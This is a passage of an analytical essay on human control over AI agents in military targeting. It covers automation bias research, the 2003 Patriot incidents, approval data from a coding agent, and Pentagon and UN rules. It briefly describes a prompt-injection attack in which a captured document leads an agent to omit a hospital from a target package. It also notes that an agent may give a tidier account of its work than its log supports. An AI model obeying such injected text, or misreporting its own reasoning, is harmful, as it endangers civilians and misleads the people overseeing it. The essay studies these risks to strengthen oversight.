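In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A score of 1 means the results always improved with more automation, and −1 means they always got worse.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
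|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation therefore improved performance in ordinary conditions but worsened it after a breakdown. The trade-off was sharpest in experiments where the software went from analysing information to choosing actions. In those experiments, the score for ordinary performance rose to 0.68 and the score after a breakdown fell to −0.90. An image classifier that labels a lorry is analysing information, but the agent at the brickworks was choosing actions when it picked a bomb and drafted the order.

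The figure of −0.90 needs some caution because it seems to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The results for situation awareness were also mixed. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Endsley herself worked on both of the experiments that found an improvement, including *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports mixed results in research on cars as well, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself.

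Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection in a reply to Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 experiment. They doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system, and would rather develop principles from studies of real work. The objection is reasonable, because most of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. Nobody has reproduced in a laboratory the shifts, rivalries, lawyers and dozen programs of a targeting headquarters.

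The experiments also differ from targeting in how the automation fails, which probably makes their results too optimistic. Recovery was measured after complete breakdowns, when people had to do the job by hand. An agent that has mislabelled a lorry carries on to the weapon and the harm estimate, and the officer has no signal that it is time to take over.

### Bad advice about missiles

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, looked for it while helping to design the controls of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. The US Navy expected up to 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose quickly which missile to send.

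Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half each, then looked at a printed table of missiles and targets and circled the missile they would redirect to a new target. Each student did this once with the table alone and once with symbols that ranked the missiles by how well they fitted the new target. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had also received a piece of intelligence that the computer's formula couldn't take into account.

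With the ranking, students decided significantly faster, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They usually chose well when the ranking was right and made more mistakes when it was wrong. The students with the wrong ranking had an extra fact to consider, which may have made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain don't claim to have proved that the ranking caused the mistakes, but they thought the risk was serious enough to change the design. The computer would search for every missile with enough fuel and the correct warhead, which is tedious for a person, but it would no longer recommend one.

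In this experiment, as with the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab, the software's answer left out a fact that somebody knew. The students could see the intelligence it omitted here, and some still followed its ranking.

### Random advice about killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond when a robot agrees or disagrees with a judgment they have already made. Each participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Participants did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

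The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were less accurate than chance after the robot disagreed with them. When it agreed, they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. A version that only displayed its opinion in a text box, which resembles a target package much more than a humanoid robot does, changed people's minds in 65.1 per cent of cases.

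These results are a poor guide to how often officers would defer. Holbrook and colleagues state that they didn't design the task to resemble real military targeting, and participants who saw a picture briefly and were starting to forget it had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to have seen it better. Participants were more likely to keep their first answer when it was right, and those who kept it had been more confident in it. An analyst who can look at the picture again should be harder to sway.

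The experiment weakens the case for one popular remedy, having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Every participant did that, and most still switched after seeing it.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance*.

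The Board found that the batteries followed a largely automatic procedure and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The share of alarms that are false depends on the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles. Suppose the software misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as an attack. It would raise about four false alarms in the campaign, alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 1,000 missiles, the same software would still have raised four false alarms, but fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. A crew trained for the second kind of war would be right to fire quickly, but the same habit would be dangerous in Iraq.

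The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describes one of the incidents. A Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles from all over the world. The battery sent the jet an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because of a power failure that the jet's crew didn't know about.

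The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had covered general threats and not how to recognise a false alarm. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. They fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed both men in the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

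Automation bias was only part of the cause. Both reviews also blame the identification equipment, and the British one adds airspace planning and poor communications. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, with eight of nine engagements confirmed as successful and the ninth probably so. But it also recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new displays, software and training to support this. At this battery a person controlled the launch, but the crew had no reason to doubt the label and nobody had trained them to look for one.

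### How people supervise coding agents

Programmers now supervise language-model agents all day, and companies record what the programmers do. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users reviewed them carelessly.

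Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring it. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 13.6 per cent of cases. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The Air Force hasn't published a planted-error test like this for its planning tools.

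An automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed 116, and people stopped only six of those. Adding a person as a second check would therefore have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most human approvals with the checker, and the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. Even if ordinary users had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed more than half.

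*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. A user who approves a routine-looking instruction to run a script also approves everything in the script. A commander who approves a target labelled "military vehicle, 84 per cent" is in much the same position, because the label doesn't show the evidence behind it.

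Supervision also changes with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises steadily as they use it more. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but acknowledges, in a text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may be changing a default they never liked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, attributes repeated approval to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. An approval rate doesn't show which of these explanations applies, so if the rate rises at a headquarters, the cause may be tired officers rather than a better agent.

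Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. Plans come up less often and give users more to disagree with, but many of the rejections probably mean that the agent had misunderstood what the user wanted. Users can spot that mistake because they know what they want, whereas they may not know what a command will do to a remote server.

### From programmers to officers

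Officers differ from programmers in ways that should make them more careful. They have formal training, a lawyer at hand and personal responsibility for the result, and they know that people may die. Many would also approve far fewer packages in a shift than a programmer approves requests. However, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

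Other differences make targeting harder. A programmer often finds out within minutes that the code doesn't run, but an officer may never learn that a destroyed lorry was carrying bricks. Armed forces also can't copy some of the safeguards that researchers suggest for coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes checkpoints that let people undo an agent's mistakes, so that they needn't catch every problem beforehand, but nobody can undo a strike.

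The coding data probably apply best to the most repetitive jobs in a targeting cell, though the exact percentages would almost certainly differ. An analyst who confirms hundreds of labels in Maven is doing much the same thing as a user answering permission requests, and her attention would probably fade in a similar way. A commander reviewing a single package is more like a user reading a plan. He may well notice that a strike doesn't serve his purpose, such as an attack on a bridge he needs. He is much less likely to notice that the package identifies the wrong lorry, since the plan looks the same either way.

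### What the finished package leaves out

Suppose an analyst compares three pictures of the brickworks. In one, a straight shape behind the lorry looks like a launch rail. She checks an older picture, finds the same shape there and decides it is a drainpipe. She can't work out what is in the crates, so she writes "probable rocket carrier". The only sign of doubt in her file is the word "probable", but she knows what she is unsure about, which other doubts she has ruled out and how.

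Ten minutes before the strike, an officer might receive a report that a builder is collecting roof beams from the brickworks. If she did the comparison herself, she will see at once that the beams could explain the crates, but she may miss the connection if she has only read "probable". What she learned from the comparison matters most when something changes, which is also when a commander most needs someone to speak up.

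Commanders rarely compared the pictures themselves, but they could ask someone who had. When an agent builds the whole target package, the commander knows about as much as before but no longer has that person to ask. The out-of-the-loop loss can therefore be severe even in a headquarters where the job of approving strikes hasn't changed.

The commander can question the agent instead of the analyst, and in some respects the agent is a better source. Its log lists every search it ran, while the analyst may have forgotten a detail such as a drainpipe by the next morning. But somebody has to think of the right question, and people usually think of it because they have struggled to interpret similar pictures. The agent also generates its answer when asked, so it may give a tidier account of the identification than the log supports.

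### When people do catch errors

Automation also has benefits. In the meta-analysis, it improved ordinary performance and tended to reduce workload, though the evidence on workload was mixed. In a simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, people supervised several drones at once. When their workload was low, their ways of thinking held up fairly well as the automation increased. A targeting officer who no longer spends the morning copying coordinates could use the time to ask what a building is used for.

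*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also gives some support for leaving the last step to a person. In the experiment, a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with this arrangement than when the computer did everything, and they tracked more accurately than when they did everything themselves. But the experiment measured how alert and precise the pilots were, so it is little evidence that they would have noticed a wrong target.

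Rest and time also help. Testers at the start of a session caught more than three times as many dangerous commands as those who had been clicking for a long time. A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and the Kunduz gunship's crew, who had more than an hour over the target, raised doubts. These cases suggest limiting how many packages one person approves in a shift and setting a minimum time for each.

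However, armed forces might not let reviewers keep the saved time. Maven's supporters see it as a gain that 20 people can do the work of 2,000, and in DASH-2 one company's software produced more plans in an hour than a person could skim in a working week. Reviewers also relax if they believe someone or something else is checking, as some Central Command staff reportedly did when they counted on Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike. Reviewers do better when fresh, but even at the start of a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

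### Losing awareness and losing skill

Endsley and Kiris listed two things an operator may lose: awareness of the situation and the skill to do the job. The two losses call for different remedies. An operator can lose awareness in minutes and regain it almost as quickly. An officer who hasn't followed the brickworks can catch up in half an hour by opening the original pictures and reading the report about the night deliveries.

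Analysts lose skill slowly, and half an hour with the file won't restore it. An analyst who has only confirmed labels for three years may open the same pictures and see nothing wrong, because she no longer knows what a launch rail looks like from above. A new analyst may never have learned. The decline can go unnoticed for as long as the software works well, and the experienced people who could have noticed it retire in the meantime. Experiments that last an afternoon can't measure this decline, so there is much less evidence about skill than about awareness.

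The military has already lost targeting skills once, without agents causing it, as General Shanahan found when he looked for trained people in 2017. Rebuilding such a workforce takes years, and a headquarters would discover that it needed one at the start of a major war.

Regular practice would slow the decline, and it needn't take much time. Suppose 20 analysts together confirm 2,000 of the agent's labels a week. If each analyst also identified five of those objects from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer, they would cover 5 per cent of the total. At 15 minutes per object, this would take each analyst an hour and a quarter a week. Each disagreement with the agent would give the team a case to investigate. Over a few months, the headquarters would also learn how often the agent is wrong, which approval rates don't show. A busy commander would be tempted to cancel this practice first,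 because skipping it would cause no visible problems that week.

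## Where rules and critics place human control

A rule could stop a busy headquarters from cancelling its analysts' practice. But the main texts on human control, a Pentagon directive and a draft by a UN group of experts, deal with weapons. Most of the agents in the US programmes only prepare decisions about using weapons. Davidovic argues that human judgement loses its influence during that preparation, before anyone is asked to approve a strike.

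### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The phrase dates from the original 2012 directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving its ambiguities in place. The phrase still lacked a clear definition in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

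The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon allows autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. All but some defensive and non-lethal systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would always make the final decision therefore goes further than the written rule.

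Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Their software may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and rank the selected ones. The exemption from review therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. If an agent shows an operator one lorry and the operator clicks on it, the operator has formally selected the target, but the agent chose which lorry to show.

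The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* also excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which the 2012 version did not list among its exclusions. The change may only spell out what the Pentagon already meant, since the older version was also about weapons. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system roughly as a weapon together with the equipment, services and people it needs to be self-sufficient. The exclusion probably covers planning software at a headquarters, because a ship's crew can launch a cruise missile without Maven, though a lawyer could argue that targeting software is part of the equipment the weapon needs.

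The table applies these definitions to the agent in the lorry story.

| Where the agent runs | Does the directive apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| At a headquarters, sending a package and a draft order to a separate squadron | Probably not | The directive's testing and design rules don't cover the agent |
| In the control system of an armed drone, with an operator selecting the target | Yes, as part of a semi-autonomous weapon | Testing, training and a clear interface, but no senior review |
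| In the same drone, with permission to attack any rocket carrier it finds | Yes, as part of an autonomous weapon | The same requirements, plus senior review |

The third arrangement counts as autonomous because the Pentagon considers choosing a type of target too general to count as an operator's selection. By that reasoning, an AFATDS channel that fires at any rocket launcher would look autonomous too, but the directive also excludes unguided munitions, such as ordinary shells.

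In the first two rows, the agent does the same work and a person presses the same button. But only the second arrangement would have to use data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and be retested after software changes. Those requirements would be useful at a headquarters, especially after the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven.

The Pentagon's directive could cover software that identifies targets, ranks them or pairs them with weapons without covering every map. The reasonable argument for keeping it narrow is that if it covered everything that informs a strike, officials would have to apply weapons rules to maps and weather forecasts.

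The Senate Armed Services Committee moved slightly in that direction in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define what the phrase requires. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. A record of an agent's logic could show why it presented three options and dropped the rest, if lawmakers applied the rule to planning software as well as weapons. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

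### The UN draft and the November 2026 conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members set up the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to discuss possible rules. The group's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

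Because the definition joins its tasks with "and", it excludes most of the agents described so far, such as software that identifies and selects a target but leaves the attack to a person. The *CCW Report*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, explains that the chair had put "identify" back into the definition. Some delegations worried that this would narrow it, since a weapon would now have to do three tasks without a person to qualify. The chair tried to reassure them with a note that a weapon can still qualify if a person sets the parameters of its targets.

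For weapons that do qualify, the experts wrote that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with the law of war. They listed measures to secure it:

- A person assesses the legal obligations, including the effects of how the weapon identifies and selects targets.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
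- People can deactivate it in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

The experts also want states to reduce automation bias. These measures would suit targeting agents. Under the limit on changing mission parameters, designers would have to decide which sub-goals an agent may set alone, such as whether it may move a drone away from a road that someone else wanted watched.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft calls for human control but doesn't clearly ban weapons that lack it. It also regretted that the experts had deleted an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using it. An agent that can't explain why it ignored a report would have trouble meeting that requirement.

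The group adopted its final report in September 2026, with "control and human judgment" replacing the earlier phrase. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), considered the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, although the report left out some of the progress delegations had made.

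Those negotiations didn't follow. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the review conference in Geneva. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a text that would have them "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms. By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

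The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

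Even a binding treaty would have done little about target packages if it had kept the December draft's definition. The experts left that definition open to modification, so they could extend it to software that selects targets for people to attack. But Russia and the United States resisted rules for weapons that act alone, so they seem unlikely to accept broader ones.

A spoken promise between the United States and China goes further in one respect, because it covers "military decisions", which could include the choice of a sensor or a label. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and a commander who clicks a button would count as "involved".

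### The case for final approval

Final-approval control is the view that human control is secured if a person authorises each strike. A wrong label in a database kills nobody until someone acts on it, so a person who can refuse any strike can stop the effects of any earlier mistake. Investigators can also identify someone who must answer for the result. Outsiders can check for an approval step fairly easily, but they can hardly assess thousands of small judgements inside a staff. Commanders approved strikes from summaries long before agents existed, and most people did not conclude that the commanders had lost control.

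The Pentagon relies on this view when it promises that Agent Network leaves commanders in charge of every decision. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), written at a Brazilian aeronautical institute, sets out the view in more detail. The paper proposes an orchestrator that divides requests from Brazil's navy, army and air force among specialised agents, each with access to only some tools and data. A human must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems, and the agents can't start an attack.

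An agent's permissions depend on its work. Agents have the most freedom with administrative data, where they only produce reports and analyses. At the strategic level they write analyses for generals and the defence ministry, and at the operational level they propose courses of action to a commander. Tactical agents may read live sensor data but can only issue alerts and suggestions. Each recommendation must include evidence that a person can trace to its sources.

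Braga and colleagues haven't built a prototype, but they explain how they would test one in a simulated exercise. They would measure how long people take to approve a recommendation and how often they override the agents. Overrides might be rare because the agent is excellent or because nobody is checking it. Approval times help to distinguish the two, since officers who approve ten-page packages in eight seconds aren't reading them.

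Their most useful measure compares the agents' proposals with courses of action that experts have defined. This would show how many of the experts' options the agents missed, which a person at the approval gate can't see. The measure works only in an exercise, though, because nobody has such a list in a war.

The gate doesn't cover the steps that lead to a recommendation, such as a database search or a decision to skip a report. Designers could require approval for those steps too, but a single target package might then generate hundreds of requests, and people who face that many soon approve almost everything. Designers therefore have to decide which choices a person should review, and their decision largely determines how much control final approval provides.

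An enemy could also tamper with the evidence before it reaches the commander. Braga and colleagues discuss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They cite research in which attacks on groups of communicating agents without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time. An instruction hidden in a captured document might lead an agent to leave a hospital out of a target package that otherwise looked complete. Braga and colleagues want designers to keep untrusted material from changing an agent's behaviour. This would protect the commander better than asking them to read the package more carefully.

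### The case for distributed control

Distributed control is the view that human control consists of judgements made by many people throughout the targeting cycle. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof developed it by studying how armed forces carry out strikes. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) examines air operations with guided bombs. A pilot may release a bomb through cloud at coordinates that other people supplied, without ever seeing the target. Analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders may have spent days on that target before take-off. Ekelhof places human control in their combined work, so a strike can be under much more human control than the pilot's role alone suggests.

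This account includes human checks that a focus on final approval misses. In the first version of the lorry story, the analyst who opened the original reports kept a false piece of evidence out of the file, though she had no authority over the strike. The commander could also question the people who had done the work.

Minab shows a weakness in this view. Many people handled that target over the years, but each seems to have relied on the same database entry, so involving more people did little to protect the school. When many people share responsibility, everyone can also assume that someone else has checked. Such a case can end as the Kabul strike did, with Said finding an "aggregate process breakdown" but no individual guilty of a crime.

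It is also unclear how many human judgements an armed force can remove before distributed control is gone. The officer who set the agent's threshold at 80 per cent and the programmers who chose its tools all made judgements, so a supporter of automation could say that control is still distributed, only among different people. To answer that, defenders of distributed control need a way to tell which judgements are close enough to a strike to count.

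### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic offers such a test. Her argument concerns language-model agents that do data fusion, which means merging information from many sources into one picture, along with intelligence analysis and battle management. It has four steps:

1. These agents take over initiative, interpretation, the setting of sub-goals and the use of memory.
2. Fusion and analysis largely explain why a force strikes one target and not another.
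3. Human judgement amounts to control only if it forms a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome.
4. When these agents do the fusion and analysis, human judgement no longer does that, so the requirement for human control isn't met.

She uses "initiative" to mean that the agent decides when to gather more evidence and when to involve a person. For example, an agent that remembers that tree shade changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle last week might accept a lower confidence score for a similar vehicle today without asking anyone. Interpretation includes working out what the agent's own instructions require. Even if developers write down when the agent must consult a person, the model may have to judge whether that situation has arisen.

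Sub-goals matter because the agent has to restate a commander's purpose as tasks, and may rearrange those tasks later. Memory makes the agent's behaviour harder to assess. If it treats two apparently identical lorries differently, an observer may not be able to tell whether it used stored information about one of them or made a mistake.

A rough calculation supports her second step. Suppose agents reduce 10,000 possible targets to three, and a commander picks one or rejects them all. The agents have halved the list about 11.7 times. The commander's choice among four options equals two more halvings, so the agents do about 85 per cent of the narrowing. This calculation doesn't measure how important each choice is. The commander's decision to attack no one may matter more than everything the agents did.

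The steps hold better for some targets than for others. If a missile base has been on a target list for twenty years, the human decision to list it explains most of why a force attacks it, even if an agent assembled the latest package. If an agent finds, labels and proposes a lorry within twenty minutes, the agent's choices explain much more. Davidovic herself names two main drivers of a strike, the intentions behind the operation and the data about targets. A commander who sets narrow aims keeps more influence over the intentions.

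Designers can also withhold some of the four powers from an agent. They can erase its memory between targets, or have ordinary code stop the program whenever a score falls below 80 per cent, so that no model interprets the rule. Davidovic recommends such fixed components. Her argument is therefore strongest against agents that have all four powers, and she limits her conclusion to a subset of agents.

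### Objections and her replies

Critics can say that people exercise judgement when they design and test an agent. Many diplomats already accept that human decisions made before a weapon is used are a form of control. Davidovic replies that such judgement can be too far from the outcome to explain it, because the agent rewrites its sub-goals and adapts to what it remembers.

Davidovic's reply works well against a general-purpose agent but less well against a narrow one. An officer who sets a target weight in AFATDS can predict how the program will use it, and an investigator can trace a strike back to that number. An agent with fixed tasks and thresholds falls somewhere between AFATDS and a general-purpose agent. She goes too far in suggesting that neither the developers' nor the commander's intent could sufficiently explain any outcome of such a system, since some agents will do just what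 people tested them to do.

Davidovic acknowledges that live oversight, in which people watch the agents work and can intervene, is a more serious objection. She answers that agents process too much, too fast and too unpredictably for a person to follow, so other agents would have to do the watching. The human overseers would then judge whether the software was performing well, rather than whether the vehicle at the brickworks was a rocket carrier, and they would need different training.

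She is probably right that people cannot follow every step live, but she seems too pessimistic in doubting that they could review the work afterwards without agents. A team could redo 20 of 2,000 target packages from the original evidence to see how often the agents go wrong and which mistakes they repeat. This check would not protect the other 1,980 targets until someone corrected the faults it found. Ordinary software can also enforce boundaries and no-strike lists without interpreting anything, so some oversight needs neither a person nor another agent.

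The most common objection is that a person still decides. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells her that the suspect resembles someone seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi, so she charges an innocent man. The charge required her signature, but what the officer included and left out mainly explains the mistake.

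The comparison shows why a signature isn't enough, but a good prosecutor can do more than sign. She can ask where the suspect was that night and send the officer to find out. A commander can likewise ask for the original reports or another hour of video. If commanders often return packages, and some strikes don't happen as a result, their judgement helps determine what the force attacks. Armed forces can therefore count how often commanders asked for new evidence and how often the answer changed the decision, as well as counting approvals.

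In the police case, a person chose to leave out the alibi and can answer for that choice. If an agent had left it out, an investigator would have to seek an explanation from its log, its instructions and the people who tested it. An agent and a human staff both select the evidence a commander sees, and the main difference is that the staff can say what they thought of the evidence they left out.

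Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic because armed forces and companies are already adopting them. She argues that governments should stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it has no real effect, and work more on testing and technical limits. She also wants them to limit how far removed human judgement may be from an outcome, depending on whether they want it for safety, responsibility, human dignity or the stability of institutions. A commander's signature, for example, might be enough to assign responsibility but do very little for safety.

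### A commander who reads everything

Suppose the commander in the agent's version of the lorry story is rested and has time. She spends twenty minutes on the package, watches the whole video, compares the two bombs and asks the lawyer about the harm estimate. Everything in the package is consistent, and she approves the strike, although no person chose where to point the sensor, labelled the lorry or drew up the options.

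This case is close to the ideal under final-approval control. A competent person with time and authority made the decision, so the evidence about inattentive operators does not apply. Under distributed control, most of the human contribution is missing, unless the agent's designers count as part of it.

Two brickworks might store similar crates, with rockets inside the crates at one and roof beams inside those at the other. The drone video, the score of 84 per cent and the target package look the same in both cases. The commander reads both packages with equal care and approves both strikes. She can't take the difference between the crates into account because she is judging from the package.

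The commander would also approve the strike on the roof beams if people had produced an identical file, as a defender of final approval can point out. But a human staff gives the organisation more chances to produce a different file, because an analyst might read about the builder or an imagery analyst might recognise the beams. Final approval seemed reliable partly because other people had already removed some of the bad targets, so its record under human staffs is weak evidence about how well it will work with agents.

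The agent's package is not necessarily worse. The agent might check sources that the analysts would have skipped, and find the builder's delivery note in one of them. Fewer innocent people would then die, even though people made fewer of the judgements. A process with less human control can therefore be safer. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should prefer whichever process makes fewer, but nobody has published a comparison of the two.

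The commander would add something the agent lacks if she asked a question that the package didn't prompt, such as "What else is this yard used for?" Reading carefully makes her more likely to ask it, but she still may not, because a consistent package gives her little reason to.

### Who has verified the target?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but under the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

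In a protocol on mines under the same convention that the UN experts work under, states defined "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Less is feasible for a commander whose troops will come under rocket fire in two minutes than for one who has several hours.

The agent can't have this duty. The UN experts' draft states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". People may still use an agent to help them verify a target, as they use cameras and databases. In the case of the careful commander, several people could claim to have helped verify the target.

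| Person | What they did | What they could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The commander | Read the package and approved the strike | The original reports, or a new look at the crates |
| The analyst | Typed the request | Whether the night deliveries belonged to this yard |
| The officer who set the threshold | Accepted scores above 80 per cent | How often scores at that level are wrong |
| The developers and testers | Measured the agent's general performance | Whether it tends to cite reports it hasn't opened |

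The officer and the developers checked the method but not the lorry, so the duty to verify this target rests mainly with the commander and anyone who planned the attack with her. Reading the package is part of that duty, but other checks may also be feasible. Nobody read the report on the night deliveries, which was on file and would have taken five minutes to read. Unless the threat was immediate, reading it was feasible.

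A court might not blame a commander for a strike based on wrong information from an agent. In May 1999 a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office, and later checks missed the error, partly because databases still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal recommended against holding the aircrew responsible. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, since officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. The same reasoning could excuse the commander if the wrong information came from an agent, and there would be no officials at another agency to question.

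The committee also wrote that commanders must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. Part of this duty falls on whoever decides how the headquarters works. A general who replaces analysts with agents and leaves nobody with time to open the original reports makes verification harder for every commander who uses the system, and can hardly defend this later by citing a lack of time.

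Agents could also make the duty more demanding. Searching public maps for every target on a list may once have taken a staff weeks, so a commander could reasonably call it impractical. If an agent can do it overnight, it becomes hard to argue that the search wasn't feasible.

Some human verification would be feasible even at the pace of the Iran campaign. At 15 minutes per target, eleven analysts working twelve-hour shifts could have checked the first 2,000 identifications against the original evidence in the four days the strikes took.
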